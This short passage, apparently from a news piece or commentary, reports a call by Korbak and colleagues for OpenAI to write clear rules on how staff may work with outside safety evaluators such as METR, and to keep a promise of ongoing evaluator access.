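Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They also want it to keep Sam Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'. Written rules could specify which model details staff may share, who can approve exceptions and how quickly they must respond. A researcher who finds a serious problem could then call METR without having to guess whether they will be fired for it.
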